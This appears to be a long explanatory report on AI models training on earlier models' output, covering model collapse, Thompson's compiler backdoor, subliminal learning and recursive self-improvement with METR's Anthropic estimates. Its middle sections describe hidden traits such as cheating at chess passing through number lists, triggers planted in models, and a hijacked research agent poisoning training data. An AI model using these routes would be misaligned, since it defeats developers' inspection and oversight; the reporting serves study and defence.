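Text free of AI writing is harder to find than it was in 2019, because the web now contains a great deal of AI writing. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that earlier studies of the damage from synthetic text offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection contains it. Developers could use only text from before language models became popular, but the new model would then know nothing of later events. However, Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

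Rebuilding a frontier model without earlier AI would probably be slow and very expensive, but not impossible. Nobody has tried it. The practice tasks are the least certain part, because today's models train on so many that people may be unable to write as many in a reasonable time. Developers would save years of research if "without AI" still allowed training methods that AI had helped to discover.

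### What people still supply

Earlier models have not replaced people as a source of training data. AI companies' spending on data from outside suppliers has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer, and the companies also use much of their own staff time and computing power to produce data.

Human data matters most where nobody has written down what the model needs to learn. Trajectory Labs builds environments that AI developers use to train models. Some teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. To build these, the company needs people who are good at such attacks, and Peter McIntyre, who runs it, told Transformer that there are "only so many" to hire. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, points to skills such as judging research ideas or making chips, where much of the know-how is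 unwritten and held only by the people who do the work.

In Talkie, Levine and colleagues tested models on a subject missing from their training data. They gave models trained only on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and asked them to write more. The models got some right, but only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Models of the same design trained on the web did far better, because the web is full of code. The pre-1931 models improve slowly as they get larger.

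Researchers disagree about how much human data future models will need. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks that AI could find a much more efficient way to learn, and then need only a little human data to check that its skills carry over to the real world. He argues that people prove this possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Sceptics reply that synthetic data can't replace the missing human data, because a model that doesn't understand some messy real-world task can't write accurate examples of it. This objection is strong for factory work but weak for mathematics, where a program can discard the wrong examples. Davidson's argument shows that efficient learning is possible, but evolution shaped the teenager's brain over a long time, and an AI would need some way to make up for that.

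### Model collapse

If a model trains mostly on what earlier models wrote, its output can get worse with each generation. This became known as *model collapse* after a 2024 study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises the two stages they found. In the first, errors accumulate and the models drift away from the original data. In the second, rare things disappear from the output permanently.

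Sampling alone can cause the loss. Suppose one sentence in a collection of 1,000 mentions a rare bird. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning the bird. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, and each later model trains only on the previous model's sentences, the bird is missing from the training data of the second model and all its successors. After ten generations, the bird has disappeared in about 84 per cent of cases. Real models also make mistakes, which later generations copy.

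The obvious remedy is to keep the original sentences. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared what happens when each generation's output replaces the earlier data and when it is added to them. In the experiments, models of several sizes and designs moved towards collapse when the data were replaced, but not when they accumulated. Earlier work had shown, for a simple kind of model, that the error grows with each generation if the data are replaced. The paper extends that argument to prove that the error stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. Roughly, the output of generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, so the error it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

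Later work is divided on whether this is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse persists even when real data remain in the training data, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that training data that is as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic can stop a model from improving. But *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevents collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

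These results conflict less than they appear to, because "collapse" has more than one meaning. In the optimistic results, the error stops growing from one generation to the next. In the most pessimistic one, extra data stop improving the model but do not ruin it. The worst cases also assume that nobody selects the synthetic data. Developers who keep only the solutions that pass a check add information from outside the model, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. Collapse is therefore a real danger when developers recycle text carelessly, but the danger is much smaller if they keep the human data and check the synthetic data.

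### A fault that the source code does not show

A loss of quality shows up in tests sooner or later, but a fault can also pass from one generation to the next unnoticed. Thompson's 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a compiler can pass on a hidden fault even when its source code is clean.

He began with a harmless example. Programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To make a compiler recognize `\v`, somebody adds a line to the compiler's source that defines `\v` as 11, and compiles it. The new compiler can translate `\v`, so the programmer can change the line to define `\v` as `\v`. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but every later compiler still translates `\v` correctly, because each gets the number from the compiler that compiled it.

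A malicious change can survive in the same way. An attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a fault into certain programs, including the compiler itself, then removes every trace of the change from the source. When people compile the clean source with the altered compiler, the new compiler has the fault too, and so does the one after that. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* recounts that Thompson demonstrated this on an experimental victim and could log in with full control and no password. The victim did not notice even when inspecting the machine code, because the compiler had also tampered with the inspection tool.

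Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson added that he could have made the same point with other programs that handle programs, or even with the lowest-level instructions inside the hardware.

### Two remedies for compilers

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a test that uses a second compiler from an independent source:

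1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This gives a new compiler, B. Its machine code looks different from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but B should behave exactly as the source prescribes.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with the suspect compiler, byte by byte.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden fault and was made by compiling its own source, it will be identical to C, because compilers that behave alike produce the same translation. If it does have a hidden fault, C will lack that fault and the two will differ. The second compiler can be slow and have other faults, as long as it doesn't have the same hidden one. The test also requires that compiling the same source twice gives the same bytes.

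Wheeler developed the method further in a 2009 dissertation. In a mailing-list thread that followed, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust could go on forever unless people eventually took something on faith. Wheeler answered that one can count other components as part of the "compiler" and test them too. This reduces what people must take on faith, but does not eliminate it.

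The other remedy is to start again from something that people can check. GNU Guix's *Guix Further Reduces Bootstrap Seed to 25%* calls software bootstrappable if it doesn't depend on a ready-made binary file, or seed, that nobody can build from source. The Bootstrappable Builds project tries to make such seeds as few and as small as possible. Its greatest success so far is hex0, the 357-byte program at the bottom of the Guix system. The chain of builds that starts from hex0 uses no old compiler, so none can pass on a fault. People still have to trust the processor and whatever software starts the first program.

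### Subliminal learning

Trained models can pass on traits through data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025, named it *subliminal learning*, and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. The experiment works as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to have some trait, such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
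3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining numbers. It never receives the instruction about owls.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, and the teacher favoured owls, the student named the owl as its favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite, according to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. Students of a badly behaved teacher also encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data.

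The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose its answer to a question about numbers is *a* + *b*, its liking for owls is *a*, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 1, so its answer about numbers also becomes 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to give that answer. Both weights contribute equally to the answer, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now likes owls half as much as the teacher. In a different model, the answer about numbers might depend on *b* and a third weight, *c*, and the student could learn it without changing *a*. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for students that share the teacher's starting weights.

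### How robust is the effect?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA uses less computing than full training because it leaves a model's weights alone and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed on best at middling ranks, and not at all when they trained all the weights. A student trained with its model's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when that instruction was present and 12.9 per cent when it was absent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model.

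Feng and colleagues dispute the explanation. When they adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each rank, the peak at middling ranks disappeared and the smallest additions passed on traits best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest addition named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights could all change. Full training also passed on the trait, but needed far more data. Standard techniques for keeping a model close to its original state, which one might expect to protect against the effect, made it stronger.

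A shared base model helps transfer but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design. They found some transfer in every case, though it was usually tiny between unrelated models. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did. In one model family, 97 per cent of students passed this test when teacher and student were the same model, and the median rise in preference was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, 19 per cent passed, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

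However, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of its finished text. Developers increasingly use this kind of distillation, so the result matters even though the models were small.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred at the same frequencies. These numbers still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another. So the signal sometimes lies largely in how often each number occurs, which no filter for suspicious words would catch.

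More complicated traits can pass on as well, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found with teachers and students from the same base model:

| Trait | Training data | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | answers to unrelated requests | 27.3% | 59.8% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | lists of numbers | 10.9% | 58.3% |
| Answering in French if the request contains a woman's name | lists of numbers | not given | 23.5% |

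The last student never answered in French when the request contained a man's name, so it had learned part of a conditional rule without seeing a name or a word of French. A test that used only men's names would have missed this behavior. All the students remained weaker than their teachers, and some transfers needed carefully chosen training settings, so these experiments show that transfer can happen, but not that it usually does.

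When an AI company uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, and both versions come from the same base, the situation is close to the one where transfer is strongest. A new model trained from random weights should inherit less, though work by Tang and colleagues suggests it may still inherit something.

### Do the compiler remedies work for models?

Like Thompson's fault, a trait passed on through subliminal learning can go unnoticed even when people inspect the training code and read all the data, because the trait comes from the model that produced the data. But Thompson designed his compiler to pass on its fault exactly, while a trait can be passed on by accident and usually gets weaker. A trait that weakens each time it is passed on would eventually fade, unless something in training rewards it.

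Wheeler's comparison doesn't carry over directly, because nothing determines a model's correct weights the way source code determines a compiler's correct machine code. Two training runs with different random starting weights produce different final weights even if both are sound. Repeating one run exactly wouldn't help either, since the same data would reproduce the same trait.

A looser version might work. Developers could have an unrelated model write the training data, train a second student on it, and compare how the two students behave. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) proposes something similar for programs that language models write, using several independent models to check them. But independent models are hard to find. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are all closely related, because they trained on the web or on the outputs of models that did. And if developers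 use the suspect model itself to examine its successor, they have the same problem as Thompson's victim, whose inspection tool had been altered.

For a model, starting again from a checkable seed would mean using random weights, a short training program and human text. People can check the program, but there is too much text to check in full. Talkie trained on 260 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 6,500 years to read full-time. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) hopes that the developers will release the text, which is out of copyright. Outsiders could then at least check samples. A model built this way could still have faults, since it can learn bad habits from people.

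Researchers may also be able to find inherited traits in a model's weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that a trait changes a student's weights only slightly, but in nearly the same way whatever data the teacher wrote. The other effects of training are larger and vary from one data set to another. A change that recurs across unrelated data would therefore be a warning sign, even if nobody knew which trait to look for.

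Thompson's original attack also applies to models. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* describes a compiler that recognises when it is processing a trained model and inserts a hidden trigger. It concludes that people can trust a model only if they know where everything used to produce it came from.

Research agents have made this chain longer. Sarma and colleagues warned in October 2026 that agents inside AI companies have the same access as a trusted employee to the most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took control of such an agent could subtly influence the systems the company builds later. The attacker would not need subliminal learning, because an agent that prepares training data can change the data directly. But if the agent wrote only harmless-looking examples, a reviewer who read every one might approve them.

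## When each generation speeds up the next

Besides passing on data and faults, an older model can contribute research that may help the next model arrive sooner. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

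Good left out a premise about how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose each machine works 10 per cent faster than the one that designed it, but each improvement takes 20 per cent more work to find than the last. Each generation then takes about 9 per cent longer than the one before. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but progress slows down. If each improvement takes only 5 per cent more work than the last, each generation takes about 5 per cent less time and progress speeds up.

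### Adding up the gains

The simplest calculation follows a single improvement. Call its size 1, and suppose that it helps researchers find further improvements of total size *k*. Those lead to others of size *k*², and so on, for a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If *k* is 0.5, the terms are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, so the feedback doubles the original gain and then dies out. In general, the total is 1/(1 − k) when *k* is below 1, so even a *k* of 0.9 multiplies the gain by only ten. If *k* is above 1, each round adds more than the last and the total grows without limit.

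Growth without limit can still be slow. With a *k* of 1.1, the gain per round takes about 24 rounds to grow tenfold. That is 12 years if a round takes six months and 48 years if it takes two years.

Economists usually work with an equation for the speed of research, based on one that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. Let *L* be the amount of research input, such as the number of researchers, and let *c* be a constant. Then

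growth rate of A = c × L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how much extra research input speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as *A* rises. If β is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, growth slows. This seems to be normal, since industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

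Now suppose AI does the research, and the amount it does rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table shows how long *A* takes to double, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year:

| Doubling | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
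| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| All of the first ten | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

AI does all the research in every column, so full automation alone doesn't produce an explosion. In the β = 0.5 column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), calls this kind of growth hyperbolic. It notes that in natural, finite systems some obstacle usually slows the growth long before it reaches infinity, so the curve ends up S-shaped.

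### When a gain reproduces itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a more careful version of *k*, a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. χ is the fraction of the possible benefit that reaches the next system after reviewing, testing and training. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and their effects fade if R is below 1.

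If a/σ is 1.5 but people can check and use only 60 per cent of what AI produces, R is 0.9. If better checking raises the share to 80 per cent, R becomes 1.2, even though the AI is no more capable. So the change from fading to growing gains doesn't have to happen at a particular level of intelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues also require a quantity to exceed 1, but they get it by multiplying three others:

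- the return to research, which is λ/β in the equation above;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

If AI's research effort rises in proportion to *A*, the last two cancel out and the test is whether λ/β exceeds 1. Burtsev's formula gives the same result if no benefit is lost, with *a* equal to λ and σ equal to β. The main difference is that Cunningham and colleagues connect their test to data, while Burtsev studies delays and the exchange of ideas between organisations.

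In Burtsev's equations, more money, staff or computing power can speed up progress without changing R. A company can therefore advance very quickly even when its gains don't reproduce themselves. Conversely, a loop with R just above 1 starts so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. Even when research is extremely fast, the effect of a gain can't grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle, because it has to wait for the next system.

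Burtsev calculated several scenarios in which only *a* varies. Each has two milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at valuable tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much greater ability at the same tasks. Burtsev placed AGI halfway to the limit of the current research approach and ASI four-fifths of the way there:

| Scenario | *a* | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
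|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| R always below 1 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| R briefly a little above 1 | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Stronger feedback | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Very strong feedback | 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and had no measurements for *a*, so the dates are not forecasts. In the model, even feedback too weak to sustain itself brings ASI forward by 22 years. Stronger feedback shortens the time between the milestones much more than the time to the first one, so people who roughly agree about when AGI will arrive could still disagree widely about how soon the later milestones will follow. In every scenario, R eventually falls below 1 as the research approach nears its limit. A new approach could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

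R can also exceed 1 for a whole industry even when it is below 1 for every company. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 0.6 at that company and 0.5 at the other. Neither company could sustain growth alone. But if both start with a gain of 1, each gets 0.6 from its own work and 0.5 from its rival's, or 1.1 in total, and the gains keep growing. Measuring R at a single company could miss this effect.

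### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues apply their test using rough numbers. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To sustain this pace without more people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

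The researchers then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. A year or so later, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

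The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the staff's own estimates and people's work is only one part of research. The true value per point may therefore be well below 9 per cent. But that value is an average over a period when AI's usefulness was rising, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not sustaining its own acceleration, but could begin to soon.

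### Two objections from existing systems

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers as a counterexample in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). Suppose someone writes a compiler that makes programs run twice as fast, and compiles it with an ordinary one. The new compiler takes ten minutes to compile its own source, and the resulting compiler does the same job in five. Compiling the source again takes five minutes but produces the same program, so the compiler improves itself only once.

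The example shows that a system that works on itself need not keep improving. In terms of the first calculation, *k* is zero after the first round. But unlike a compiler, research agents propose changes to their own design, though the AIDE² experiment left open whether such changes speed up later ones. Chiang's objection therefore applies only if AI's useful improvements to itself run out as quickly as a compiler's do.

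François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a broader objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, and that most human ability comes from books, tools and other people. No single person has designed a mind better than a human one, so he saw little reason to expect a single machine to design one better than its own. He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist. Science, for example, produces instruments and methods that help scientists, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, yet in his view progress has been roughly steady.

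The first part of this objection holds for a solitary machine, but an AI company has thousands of copies of its models, which use human knowledge and tools and can build on one another's results. Hall similarly argued that unlimited improvement would take a community of AIs. The second part amounts to claiming that β is large compared with λ. That may be true of science as a whole, but algorithmic efficiency in AI has grown by a steady multiple each year, about threefold according to Genewein and colleagues. Progress in AI can also increase the amount of research being done, because a more efficient AI can run more copies of itself on the same chips, whereas a better theory of physics doesn't produce more physicists.

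How much extra copies help is uncertain. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, technology writer Ramez Naam reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. He finds that they solve large numbers of problems faster, but that the benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly as agents are added. If AI research consists mostly of hard problems, λ is small for additional copies. Naam acknowledges that experimental data is limited, and nobody has tested anything close to a million agents on the problems that matter most.

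### Experiments, chips and the outside world

Chollet also thought that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and coding and four for waiting while experiments run. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would cut the project to four weeks, making research 2.5 times as fast. Further improvements in the AI's thinking wouldn't make research any faster unless the AI found a way to use fewer or smaller experiments.

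Experiments take up much of AI companies' computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. The key question is how far better ideas can replace more experiments, and the attempt they cite to measure this was inconclusive. Some algorithmic advances may also show their value only in large training runs, so researchers can't find them by running many small ones.

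A similar limit applies when AI can improve only some parts of the training process. If two necessary steps each use half of the computation, making one a hundred times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 50.5, less than a twofold gain. Some parts are also close to their limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts, each of which ends unless AI also learns to improve the new bottleneck.

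More chips would ease many of these limits, but factories and power stations take years to build, so Liang's shortage of chips matters even if DeepSeek's software improves quickly. Burtsev worked through a case where ASI needs 100 times as much computation as AGI and the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the industry has eight times the capacity AGI requires when the AGI software is ready, hardware never slows the loop. With twice the required capacity, hardware delays ASI, and with three-quarters of it, hardware delays AGI as well.

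Chips create another loop, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. This loop is slower than the software loop, and politics can interrupt it. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*.

Training data might also run short, unless AI finds a way to learn from far fewer examples, which the optimists in Transformer's account think it could. Reed (2026) disagrees in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence because one can't get good at solving problems without a source of them, and the only such source is slow, difficult contact with the real world.

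The acceleration could therefore be narrow. AI might get rapidly better at optimising code, at mathematics and at the tests used in AI research, while its ability to run a factory improves at the old pace. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, this is enough to keep the loop going, because the loop depends only on the abilities that help AI research. Narrow progress could also improve other abilities, for instance if AI discovered how to make models learn from much less experience.

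### What researchers expected

Before the latest measurements, most forecasters thought a sharp acceleration was possible but unlikely. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published forecasts of the chance that by 2029 effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast as before. The median forecast was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with a strong record of forecasting, Cunningham and colleagues report.

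Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They largely agreed that AI would go from assisting developers to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about what would follow. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. The company researchers see more unpublished evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

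In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a smaller gap, from 9 to 15 per cent, but they come from a survey that probably overstates AI's benefit.

His main evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length hardly changed over the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people three hours.

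The comparison suggests that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI works in real research. It is weaker evidence that AI made no progress during those months, because researchers may hand over messier tasks as their tools improve, which would keep the success rate down. A model that needs occasional help can still save a lot of time, so research can speed up long before AI does any of it alone.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes two further views. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies with the example of mathematics, where AI went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving a famous open problem within about three years. He thinks AI research is similar,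 because much of it consists of persistently trying many fairly easy ideas.

### A doubling at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR (2026) judged that a similar report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed survey of staff. METR also judged that the report overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automated it.

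Anthropic's own estimates then rose. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

METR published its own investigation on 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It compared the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores before and after October 2025, using the company's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had since grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The result was higher than Anthropic's because the calculation included three unreleased models. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, according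 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On those central figures, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a little below Anthropic's threshold, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be above it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

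Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it was confidential and could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR found that the company's August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

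The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the overall improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model in October guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence. A twelvefold gain is also not clearly above the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, which was roughly tenfold by the time of Opus 4.8 and higher for the stronger models that came later.

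A doubling of speed, which surprised people who had expected much less, including some at METR, shows that the feedback is real but not that R is above 1. Anthropic was still adding chips and research effort, and Burtsev's equations allow a large speed-up from feedback that can't sustain itself. Settling the question would require measuring whether each new model adds more to the speed of research than the one before it, with staff and computing power held constant. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.
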